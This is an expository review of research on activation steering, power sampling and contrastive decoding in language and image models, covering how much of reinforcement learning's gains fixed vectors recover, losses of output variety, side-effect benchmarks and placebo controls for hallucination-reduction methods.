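Some vectors also worked in related models. Vectors trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94 per cent of the improvement it got from vectors trained on it directly, which suggests that both models use similar directions. But the vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

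### Copying a trained model with fixed vectors

Another version of the experiment starts from a model that has already been through reinforcement learning and measures how much of the change a constant shift can reproduce. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) froze the base model and, without using a reward, fitted a set of vectors to bring its predictions as close as possible to those of the trained model. On six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0 to 96.3 per cent of the improvement.

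One of the trained models had learned to write requested words legibly in an image, and another to include the right objects in the right arrangement. A program can check both, so taste is an unlikely explanation. The vectors are the same for every prompt, so they can't contain the words or objects a user asks for, and the frozen model has to supply them.

Meral and colleagues also looked at prompts that the base model rarely gets right. They generated four images per prompt and, for each image in turn, selected the prompts on which the other three had failed. The base model succeeded on 14.9 per cent of these held-out images. The fitted vectors raised that to about 78 per cent, almost the same as the trained model. This corresponds to a large tilt towards correctness, with a β of about 3, but the base model already produced correct images for these prompts about one time in seven.

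The results depended heavily on how the vector was found. For legible text, fitted vectors recovered 94.4 per cent of the improvement, while the average difference between the two models' activations recovered only 21.5 per cent. A model may therefore have an ability even if an averaged vector fails to bring it out.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found the same in language models. One fixed vector per layer recovered over 85 per cent of the improvement from reinforcement learning on most of their tasks, which included mathematics, science questions and programming. Some of their starting models had already learned to reason at length from a stronger model, so the vectors for those models only had to reproduce a late refinement of that ability.

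Fixed vectors did much worse when the model to copy had not been trained with reinforcement learning, and in some settings performance collapsed. Cai and colleagues' explanation is that one shift may suit most inputs if the two models behave alike, but the more they differ, the more the necessary correction depends on the input. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which tends to keep it similar to the original model.

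They also found that more than one set of vectors works. On a science benchmark, the model scored 67.5 per cent with the first set. They then trained further sets, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and the model still scored 62.0 per cent with the eighth. No single one of these directions should therefore be treated as the location of the ability.

### A base model that takes cues from a reasoning model

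Venhoff and colleagues tested whether reasoning models learn new kinds of steps, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach, or learn only when to take steps that the base model can already perform. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a reasoning model cues the steps.

They first sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, using a very small sparse autoencoder trained on the average activation of each sentence. To train a steering vector for each category, they ran the reasoning model's text through the base model and found the positions where the two models predicted different tokens. At each of these positions, they adjusted the current category's vector to make the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's token. They trained a small network alongside the vectors to set the steering strength.

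When the hybrid solves a new problem, both models predict the next token from the text so far. If the predictions match, the hybrid writes that token. If they differ, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to pick a category, and the base model generates the token with that category's vector added.

Venhoff and colleagues tested the hybrid on three sets of mathematics problems and measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model it closed. When the reasoning model had been trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed 76 per cent of the gap on average while steering only about 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For the other reasoning models, which had been distilled, meaning trained to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, the reported average is 11 per cent. That figure fits the published results only if it includes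 QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The average for the four purely distilled models is about 8.5 per cent, and for the two smallest of these the hybrid closed essentially none of the gap.

The clearest comparison pairs one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with three reasoning models. Each cell gives the accuracy of the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

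| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 |

The hybrid's improvement might come mainly from the reasoning model, which determines where the hybrid steers and which vector it uses, and whose text helped train the network that sets the strength. To test this, Venhoff and colleagues replaced one component at a time with a random choice in two hybrids, built with the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning. The complete method recovered about 77 per cent of the gap for both. Choosing the category at random at each step reduced recovery to between 20 and 28 per cent. Steering at random positions gave 28 per cent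 for the large model and −8 per cent for the small one, meaning that the small hybrid did worse than its base model. Using random directions of the same length, while keeping the positions and categories, gave −13 and −28 per cent.

The trained vectors are necessary, but they bring out fairly little without the right cues. The cues come from a model that is working on the same problem and can usually solve it. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the cues can't simply dictate the solution, because a handful of vectors applied occasionally can't carry enough information to produce correct answers.

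Steering could carry enough information to specify an answer. If the hybrid steers 50 tokens out of 500 and picks each vector from a list of 15, the choice of places and vectors could carry over 400 bits, and a three-digit answer needs about 10. Whole answers are unlikely to leak through such an awkward channel, but steering the base model whenever it is about to go wrong gives it some information about the problem. Testing how much the base model can do on its own would require a trigger that depends only on that model, and none of the four ablations uses one.

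Whether the base model already had the ability depends on what counts as the ability. The model can apparently carry out most of the steps when something else controls which kind it takes and when. Someone who knows every legal chess move but not when to make them can't play well, and the ability to choose when to take each kind of step may be most of what reinforcement learning adds.

The failure with distilled models also has more than one possible explanation. Venhoff and colleagues think that distillation teaches new kinds of step, though they acknowledge that their vectors may have been too hard to train. Cai and colleagues found a similar contrast, which makes a fluke less likely. But distilled models also disagree with their base models more often, and the hybrids built with them had to steer about 12 to 24 per cent of tokens. Distilled models may be harder to imitate with a few fixed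 vectors, whether or not they have learned new kinds of step.

### A direction that the base model has but doesn't use

The pairs for which the hybrid failed included Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied the same pair, focusing on backtracking, in which a model stops and tries another approach.

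They took solutions written by the distilled model, marked where it backtracked, and ran the text through both models. For each model, they computed a steering vector by subtracting the overall average activation from the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. Then they added each vector to each model and counted how often the words "wait" and "hmm" appeared.

The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as well as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74 (1 would mean the same direction). The base model's vector didn't directly make the word "wait" more likely, so it seems to represent something more abstract. Yet neither vector made the base model backtrack.

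Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a direction that the base model already had. The base model's activations contain a signal that could prompt it to reconsider, but nothing in the model appears to use it that way. This shows why a representation isn't the same as an ability, a problem that also arose with the gap between probes and answers on TruthfulQA.

This was a small study of one pair of models, and random noise also made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the vector did. The vectors were averages, and Meral and colleagues found that averages can miss most of what a fitted vector brings out, so a trained vector might have made the base model backtrack. But the trained vectors in the hybrid didn't improve this base model's accuracy either, so for this pair the evidence suggests that distillation added something.

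### Power sampling

Trained vectors and hybrids both bring in information from reinforcement learning. Karan and Du avoid this by using only the base model's own probabilities, with no answer key. Their sampler targets the power distribution, which sharpens the model's probabilities over whole texts, here with a power of 4. For comparison, they trained the same models with reinforcement learning on problems from MATH.

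| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
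| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling comes within 4 points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and scores higher on programming, which the training hadn't covered. Power sampling compares even more favorably on Phi, but that result is weaker evidence because reinforcement learning hardly improved Phi at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

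Low temperature, which needs no extra computation, provides 77 per cent of power sampling's improvement on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 63 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Power sampling needs nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling to get the rest. As the number of attempts per problem increased, power sampling's pass@k on MATH500 stayed above the base model's and then converged with it, as one would expect if power sampling only makes the base model's existing correct answers more common.

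Tomihari and Sato (2026) obtained similar results in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 was 50.8 per cent with ordinary sampling, 68.3 with low temperature and 71.4 with power sampling. As a control, they applied power sampling to a network with random weights, whose probabilities are unrelated to correctness. Its outputs became more probable, but its accuracy stayed at zero. This control is rather easy to pass because a random network can't write sentences, but it does confirm that the sampler adds no knowledge.

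Memorization is harder to exclude. If a model saw these problems and their solutions during pretraining, the correct solutions would be unusually probable, and sharpening would bring out memorized answers instead of reasoning. Tomihari and Sato acknowledge that they could not fully rule this out.

### Does the power distribution deserve the credit?

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that the samplers never reach their target distribution. They ran Karan and Du's method for 400 steps and found that, at high powers, it accepted a new draft almost only if it was more probable than the old one, and then got stuck. A faster alternative, Power-SMC, grows many drafts in parallel and repeatedly copies the promising ones. Its final drafts descended from only six of the original 64.

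If the samplers only search for probable text, a cruder search should do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues tried one that writes 16 drafts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. On MATH500 with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0 per cent, compared with 70.6 for Power-SMC, 63.1 for low temperature alone and 39.0 for ordinary sampling. On the other two models it came within about a point of Power-SMC. They did not test the original sampler's accuracy in this comparison, so the evidence against it comes from how it moved between drafts.

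The Power-RLOO method fine-tunes a model to match the power distribution as closely as possible. This changes the weights, so it isn't steering, but it helps show how good the distribution itself is, apart from the errors that samplers introduce. The only training signal is the probability that the original model assigns to each text.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power-SMC | Power-RLOO |
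|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.9 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. Matching the target more closely helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both tests. It helped Phi less than the faulty sampler did on mathematics, and it did not help Phi on science. Training failed with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B because the model collapsed into very short answers.

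The collapse follows from the definition of the target. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so short texts tend to be more probable, and raising the probabilities to a power above 1 increases the difference. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a text of 100 tokens is about 38,000 times as probable as one of 200 tokens. Raised to the fourth power, the ratio is about 2 × 10¹⁸. The samplers avoid the collapse only because they don't get close enough to the target.

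The critique weakens the theory of power sampling more than the idea of an elicitation overhang. A crude search using only the base model's own probabilities raised the model's score from 39 to 70 per cent, so the base model must contain a good deal of information about which of its drafts are right. Most of that gain came from low temperature, as the reduced-variety explanation predicts, but the search added about 7 points more.

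Talwar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with a power of only 1.5 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@k on MATH500 even at large k, while higher powers lowered it. Reduced variety can't easily explain that gain. Mild sharpening seems to have helped the model produce some correct solutions that ordinary sampling almost never found, as the latent-capability explanation predicts. So far, though, the evidence is one curve for one model on one benchmark.

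## Measurements of variety and side effects

Steering can raise a model's average score while making it worse at some problems. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10 per cent of its attempts, and steering raises its success rate on the first to 40 per cent but lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt averaged over both problems, doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Pass@100, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, averaged the same way, falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50 because the steered model never solves the second problem.

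| Attempts per problem | Unsteered pass@k | Steered pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 46.1 |
| 10 | 65.1 | 49.7 |
| 100 | almost 100 | 50.0 |

The unsteered model overtakes the steered one at seven attempts. Whether steering helps therefore depends on how people use the outputs. It helps someone who reads only one answer, but a programmer who can run a hundred candidate programs and keep any that pass the tests is better off without it.

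A lower pass@100 shows that right answers have become rare, not necessarily that they have disappeared. If steering had left the second problem with a success rate of 1 per cent instead of zero, pass@100 would be about 82 per cent and pass@1000 would be close to 100 per cent.

### Guidance on programming problems

Classifier-free guidance produced a milder version of this pattern on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Sanchez and colleagues tested CodeGen-350M, a small model trained to write code, at a temperature of 0.2.

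| Guidance scale | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unsteered) | 11.0 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| 1.75 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| 2.0 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 17.6 |

At a scale of 1.1, guidance raises pass@1 by 0.8 points and lowers pass@100 by 1.9 points. The pass@100 drop is about three tasks out of 164, which could easily be chance. An unusually lucky unsteered run would make every guided score in the last column look low, but it wouldn't explain why the guided scores fall from 20.1 to 17.6 as the scale increases. Pass@10 still improves at 1.1 and 1.25, so for this model the curves cross between 10 and 100 attempts.

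Sanchez and colleagues also found many individual tasks that the model occasionally solved without guidance but never solved with it. Some of these may still be solvable with guidance, since a task with a true success rate of 3 per cent has about a one in twenty chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. Some tasks will also switch in the other direction by luck, so the overall fall in pass@100 is better evidence than the list of lost tasks. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that guidance strengthens adherence to the prompt while slightly reducing variability and creativity.

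A more direct measurement of the loss of variety used another model, Falcon-7B, and about 33,000 examples from a collection of language tasks. Guidance lowered the average entropy of the next token from 5.4 to 4.7. If those figures use natural logarithms, the drop is equivalent to going from about 220 equally likely tokens to about 110. This fits the reduced-variety explanation, but it can't establish that lower entropy caused the losses on HumanEval, because the model and texts were different.

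Entropy measures how narrow a distribution is, not which tokens it favours. The instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B had about the same entropy as the guided model, but the two mostly favoured different tokens. Guidance also reordered the top tokens somewhat, which a lower temperature cannot do.

### Is narrowing a rival to latent capability?

Steering can reveal a latent capability by reducing the variety of a model's outputs, so reduced variety and latent capability are compatible explanations. In the opening example, the model already solved the first problem one time in ten. Steering made that solution common and other answers rarer, since the probabilities must sum to one. The useful question is what determines which answers become more likely.

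Suppose a model has three possible answers to a problem, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Sharpening with an exponent of 2 changes them to 66, 24 and 11 per cent. The success rate rises from 50 to 66 per cent if the first answer is right, but falls from 30 to 24 per cent if the second is. Averaged over one problem of each kind, accuracy rises from 40 to 45 per cent. Entropy falls by the same amount on both problems, so measuring it would not reveal that one improved and the other got worse.

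Sharpening whole answers can only amplify the model's existing preferences. It raises the average score when the model's most common answer is right often enough, and that could fairly be called bringing out an ability. A stronger claim of latent capability needs gains on problems where the model can give the right answer but usually gives another. O'Brien and Lewis's contrastive decoding results come close to this. Accuracy rose even when they took the most common of 20 answers, so, sampling noise aside, the contrast must have changed which answer was most common on some problems.

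In Karan and Du's pass@k measurements on mathematics, power sampling stayed ahead of ordinary sampling until the two curves met, whereas guidance on HumanEval fell below the unsteered model as k increased. Both methods concentrate probability, but only guidance seems to have made some right answers much rarer. The models and tasks also differed, so the methods may not explain the contrast.

### Repetition within one text

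Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers measure variety from the words themselves. When Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding, they used a score based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For runs of two, three and four tokens, they divided the number of distinct runs in a text by the total number of runs, then multiplied the three fractions. If each word is a token, "the cat sat the cat sat" has five pairs, of which three are distinct, four triples, of which three are distinct, and three runs of four, all distinct. Its score is 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45.

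| Text and model | Greedy decoding | Contrastive decoding | Nucleus sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-2 XL | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 XL | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Stories, GPT-2 XL | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| News, OPT-13B | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia, OPT-13B | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Stories, OPT-13B | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Contrastive decoding is usually a little more repetitive than nucleus sampling, though it is slightly less repetitive when OPT-13B generates news text. Greedy decoding is far more repetitive than either. So the readers who preferred contrastive decoding weren't simply rewarding safer, more repetitive prose.

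This score doesn't measure variety between outputs. Contrastive decoding normally uses beam search, which has no randomness, so it returns the same text every time for a given prompt, and its pass@100 would equal its pass@1. Sampling from the contrastive scores gives varied outputs, but with GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia text, it produced more repetition within each text, scoring 0.81 against 0.89 for the beam search version.

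A high diversity score doesn't necessarily mean good text either. When Li and colleagues removed the plausibility constraint, diversity rose to a perfect 1.0, but the text was gibberish, with a perplexity of about 200,000 and a score of 0.01 on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human writing. Their automatic coherence measure, which compares the meaning of the prompt with that of the continuation, can favor repetitive text. On the same Wikipedia prompts, greedy decoding scored 0.62 and nucleus sampling 0.57, because a text that keeps repeating one relevant sentence stays on topic.

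### Steered texts that resemble one another

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues measured how similar steered responses to different prompts become in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). They wanted examples of bad behaviour to train detectors, so they steered models towards toxicity, hallucination, flattery and answers that contradict a supplied document. A high "success" score in this study therefore means worse behaviour.

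The experiments used two sizes of the OLMo-2 model, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and four ways of finding a steering vector. At each of ten steering strengths, the model wrote one response to each of 100 prompts. One measure of variety was how well a file of all the responses compressed. Compression programs save space by storing repeated phrases only once, so similar responses produce a smaller file.

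For each model and concept, Deshpande and colleagues calculated the correlation between steering strength and variety across the set of responses. It was strongly negative in seven of the eight combinations, reaching −0.93. The exception was flattery in the smaller model, where variety rose with strength (0.73). Vocabulary within individual responses changed much less, and hardly changed for toxicity and unfaithful answers. A reader checking responses one at a time could therefore miss the loss of variety across the set.

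These correlations measure how consistently variety fell, not how far, so even a tiny decline at every step could produce a value of −0.93. Each correlation is calculated from only ten steering strengths per method. Response length can also distort compression, so the researchers cut longer responses to the median length, which they acknowledge only reduces the problem.

As steering strength increased, responses from the smaller model mostly got shorter and those from the larger model got longer. A rater biased toward long answers could therefore prefer the unsteered version of the smaller model and the steered version of the larger one, even with the same target trait. A separate scoring model rated both models' responses as less coherent as strength increased.

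To check whether the steered texts were useful, Deshpande and colleagues trained detectors on them instead of on real examples of bad behaviour, then tested the detectors on real text. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a random bad response above a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. With a vector made from a simple difference of averages, a detector trained on weakly steered hallucinations (a strength of 0.4) scored 0.988, almost as good as the 0.998 from real examples. At a strength of 1.0, the score was 0.645.

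For answers that contradict a supplied document, the same increase in strength lowered the detector's score from 0.693 to 0.569. Detectors trained on prompted examples scored 0.620. Across all detectors for this trait, those trained on texts that displayed it more successfully tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.57). Over all four traits, steered data beat prompted data in only 29 of 112 runs.

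Deshpande and colleagues call variety a critical axis for tuning, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that strong steering spoils the data. For unfaithful answers, a combination of success and coherence had almost no correlation with detector quality (−0.05), and adding a measure of variety raised the correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure. For flattery, the correlation went from 0.38 to between 0.35 and 0.43. With 28 runs per trait, these differences could be noise, and the collapse at high strength may be due more to incoherence than to a lack of variety.

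### When steering widens variety

Nothing in the mathematics requires steering to narrow a model's outputs at every strength. Under the tilting formula, where p is the unsteered probability, t the promoted quantity and β the strength, the entropy H of the steered distribution changes at the rate

dH/dβ = −Cov(log p, t) − β Var(t),

with the covariance and the variance taken over the steered outputs. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the method promotes outputs that the unsteered model considers unlikely, which spreads probability more evenly. The second term is never positive. It is zero at the start and increasingly matters as β grows.

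The restaurant review with three possible next words shows the effect of both terms. Guidance promotes "superb", which isn't the model's most probable word, so entropy rises slightly at a guidance scale of 1.1, from 1.030 to 1.032. By a scale of 1.5, the second term outweighs the first and entropy has fallen to 1.00. Mild steering should therefore increase variety in some settings and reduce it in others, while very strong steering should reduce it almost everywhere.

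Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, found a setting where steering mostly increased variety. They asked four open models to write short texts on given topics or with a given sentiment in 11 languages, including German, Slovak, Amharic and Maltese. One of their steering vectors pointed towards the target language and away from the other ten. Another, the "quality vector", pointed towards text written by people and away from the same text after machine translation into another language and back.

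When the prompt contained no example texts, steering generally increased both the variety of letter sequences and the spread of meanings. The effect was strongest when the researchers added the vector at early layers, and weak on Gemma-2-27B, one of the larger models. When the prompt did contain examples, the results were mixed. The spread of meanings increased in 16 of 24 combinations of model, vector and layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 57 per cent in one combination and fell by 45 per cent in another.

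Two differences might explain why this study and the previous one disagree. Deshpande and colleagues used 100 different prompts, while the models here produced many texts from the same short prompt, which may make their unsteered outputs very repetitive. The quality vector also pointed towards human writing in general, whereas a vector for toxicity or flattery points towards one narrow kind of response.

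Some of the extra variety may also come from damaged output. Cegin and colleagues averaged their variety scores over several steering strengths, and at the higher strengths the Llama models often produced repetitive text or none. As scored by an LLM judge, early steering with the language vector lowered fluency, use of the right language and fit to the requested label by about 10 per cent each on Llama-3.1-70B. When the prompt contained examples, the same steering increased the spread of meanings by 44 per cent but made the letter sequences 30 per cent less varied.

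The quality vector caused only slight losses, and its texts were useful for training classifiers. When the prompt contained no examples, early steering improved the trained classifier in 43 of 44 combinations of language and model. But the researchers had picked the best of four steering strengths for each language and task, and the unsteered model has no such setting to tune. With a single strength per model and layer, steering still improved the classifier in 35 of 44 combinations.

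### Steering separate attempts apart

Researchers can also steer for variety. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, STARS, in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*. STARS runs several attempts at a prompt in parallel and pushes their activations apart. At every token, it takes one activation vector from each attempt and adds a different steering vector to each. The steering vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another.

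The method chooses these vectors to enlarge the volume that the steered activations span. Two vectors of given lengths span more area the closer they are to being at right angles. If the columns of H are the activations and those of V are the steering vectors, the volume is the square root of det((H + V)ᵀ(H + V)). Finding the best V exactly would take too long, so the method takes one approximate step per token.

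Zhu and colleagues tried it on writing software tests. Each model wrote 20 tests for a program, and the score was coverage, the share of the program's lines that at least one test ran. With Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1.0, coverage rose from 60.0 to 91.1 per cent. With Gemma-1.1-2B it rose from 5.4 to 34.8 per cent, although the share of tests with valid syntax fell from 89.9 to 79.8 per cent.

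Most of the improvement on Qwen appears even with one test per program, where variety between tests can't matter. In that setting, steering raised coverage from 57.2 to 82.2 per cent. The share of tests with valid syntax also rose from 18 to 72 per cent, and the share that ran without error rose from 12 to 42. The unsteered model was evidently failing at something basic that steering somehow corrected. Variety may account for part of the rest, since going from 1 test to 20 added 8.9 percentage points of coverage with steering and 2.8 without.

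The second benchmark asked models for scientific ideas, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. At a temperature of 0.2, steering raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score for the number and variety of its ideas from 2.68 to 5.09 out of 10, with no change in originality. Raising the temperature to 1.0 without steering produced a higher score, 5.42. Steering at that temperature added another 0.4 points, which is a fairer measure of its benefit.

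### Eleven side effects and a prompt

Loss of variety is only one possible side effect. A vector that makes a model mention fishing might also make it worse at arithmetic or easier to talk into harmful answers. To check for such side effects, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a set of tests called SteerScope, described in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of the Gemma-2 chatbot. An LLM judge scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each response expressed a target concept, and the researchers used eleven other measures to track what else changed.

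The eleven measures cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, easy mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, how often attempts to extract harmful answers succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless requests. Yang and colleagues subtracted each steered score from the unsteered one, reversing the sign where a lower score is better, and divided the result by the measure's range. The composite side effect is the average of these eleven values. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten points on a scale of 100.

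Prompting originally beat every steering method on the AxBench benchmark, but one newer steering method, A-PSR, now beats prompting on the overall score. A-PSR learns a steering direction for every layer and adjusts the strength from token to token. However, AxBench counts only two side effects, relevance and fluency. When all eleven side effects were counted, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without causing more side effects. On the larger Gemma model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points, but its composite side-effect score worsened by 0.12.

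The table shows part of the trade-off on the smaller model, for English requests. Every column uses the 0 to 2 scale.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed one-line prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

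A-PSR expressed the concept about a third more strongly than the better prompt did, but lost more than four times as much relevance. The simplest steering vector scored worse than that prompt in every column. Methods that learn their vectors from examples of the desired output generally did better than those that only average or sort activations.

The composite gives refusals of harmless requests the same weight as mathematics, which is arbitrary. Yang and colleagues therefore recalculated it with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of these sets, nothing beat the prompt on both concept and side effects. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

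This doesn't show that prompting is best. A prompt has no adjustable strength, so it gives a single point on the trade-off, and A-PSR reaches levels of expression that the prompt doesn't. For someone who needs the concept to be unmistakable, the extra side effects may be worth it. The tests may also favour prompting, because a chatbot told to mention fishing can probably still answer a multiple-choice quiz as if it had received no such instruction, while a steering vector acts on every question whether or not the concept is relevant.

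Side effects often got worse when Yang and colleagues applied interventions built from English data to requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The target concept usually appeared about as strongly as it did in English, so testing only for the concept would have missed the problem. The loss of relevance grew for 11 of 13 methods and the loss of fluency for 9. For the difference of averages, the fluency loss more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58.

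At low strength, steering the smaller Gemma towards certain concepts had the side effect of slightly raising its score on MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, even though the concepts were not chosen to help with exams. Reversing the vectors removed the gains or turned them into losses. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that concepts are entangled inside the model, so pushing it towards one also shifts others.

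The reversal suggests that the gain depends on the vector's direction and isn't a general benefit of small disturbances. But the covariance identity implies a reversal for any vector that affects the score. At low enough strength, opposite vectors have equal and opposite effects, so one of them must raise the score. A small gain in accuracy from one mild steering vector is therefore weak evidence that the vector carries anything relevant to the questions.

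## Control experiments that remove the supposed cause

A placebo control, which removes the supposed active part of a method, such as the comparison with a weaker model, is a stronger test than reversing a vector. If the score still rises just as much, the stated mechanism did not produce the gain. If the gain disappears, the removed part matters, though perhaps not for the stated reason.

### Invented objects in image descriptions

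The most complete set of such controls concerns models that answer questions about images. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. One theory is that the error comes from language patterns learned in training, so a model that has learned from many descriptions of kitchens may mention a fridge whether or not the image contains one.

Several methods try to correct this with a form of contrastive decoding in which the weak model is the same model under a handicap. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction to the prompt, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least important parts of the image. If z is a token's logit on the normal input and z* is its logit under the handicap, the new logit is

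z + α(z − z*),

with α usually set to 1. The difference z − z* is the correction. The handicapped run should depend more on language habits, so subtracting it should leave what the model sees. All three methods also use the plausibility constraint, at the usual setting of one tenth.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The right answer to half of the questions is "Yes". Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the model LLaVA-v1.5-7B with greedy decoding. The table gives percentages for two subsets of POPE, which use images from the COCO and GQA collections.

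| Measure | Greedy decoding | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO: accuracy | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 |
| COCO: answers "Yes" | 39.2 | 46.4 | 42.3 |
| GQA: accuracy | 80.9 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| GQA: answers "Yes" | 54.0 | 63.3 | 57.8 |

Both methods make the model answer "Yes" more often. This helps on the COCO questions, where it answered "Yes" too rarely, and hurts on the GQA questions, where it already answered "Yes" slightly too often. The shift comes from subtracting handicapped runs that mostly answer "No". With a noisy image, the model answers "Yes" to only 28.2 per cent of the COCO questions, apparently because the noise hides objects. In one example, the model counted four uncut fruits in a clean image, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

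Yin and colleagues then tested two tricks unrelated to hallucination. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close. On the COCO questions, the second trick beat VCD in all nine combinations of model and subset. On two other image collections, where the models' answers were more evenly split between "Yes" and "No", VCD scored below greedy decoding in all twelve comparisons, and the second trick usually scored lower than VCD.

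The tricks show that a push towards "Yes" is enough to produce the gain on COCO, but VCD may still have other effects, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

### What the constraint does under sampling

Many papers report gains from these methods under sampling, where the plausibility constraint helps by itself. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA is asked whether an image contains a cell phone. It gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2 per cent and "Yes" 8.8 per cent, so sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes "Yes" because its probability is below the cut-off of 9.12 per cent, so the sampled answer is always right.

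On the GQA questions, the constraint alone raised sampling accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and VCD raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Yin and colleagues put the constraint's gain at about 2.5 points in their text, which doesn't match their table. Averaged over three models and three subsets, the constraint's gain was about 70 per cent of VCD's and larger than ICD's or SID's. Yin and colleagues' claim that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains is therefore a little strong for VCD.

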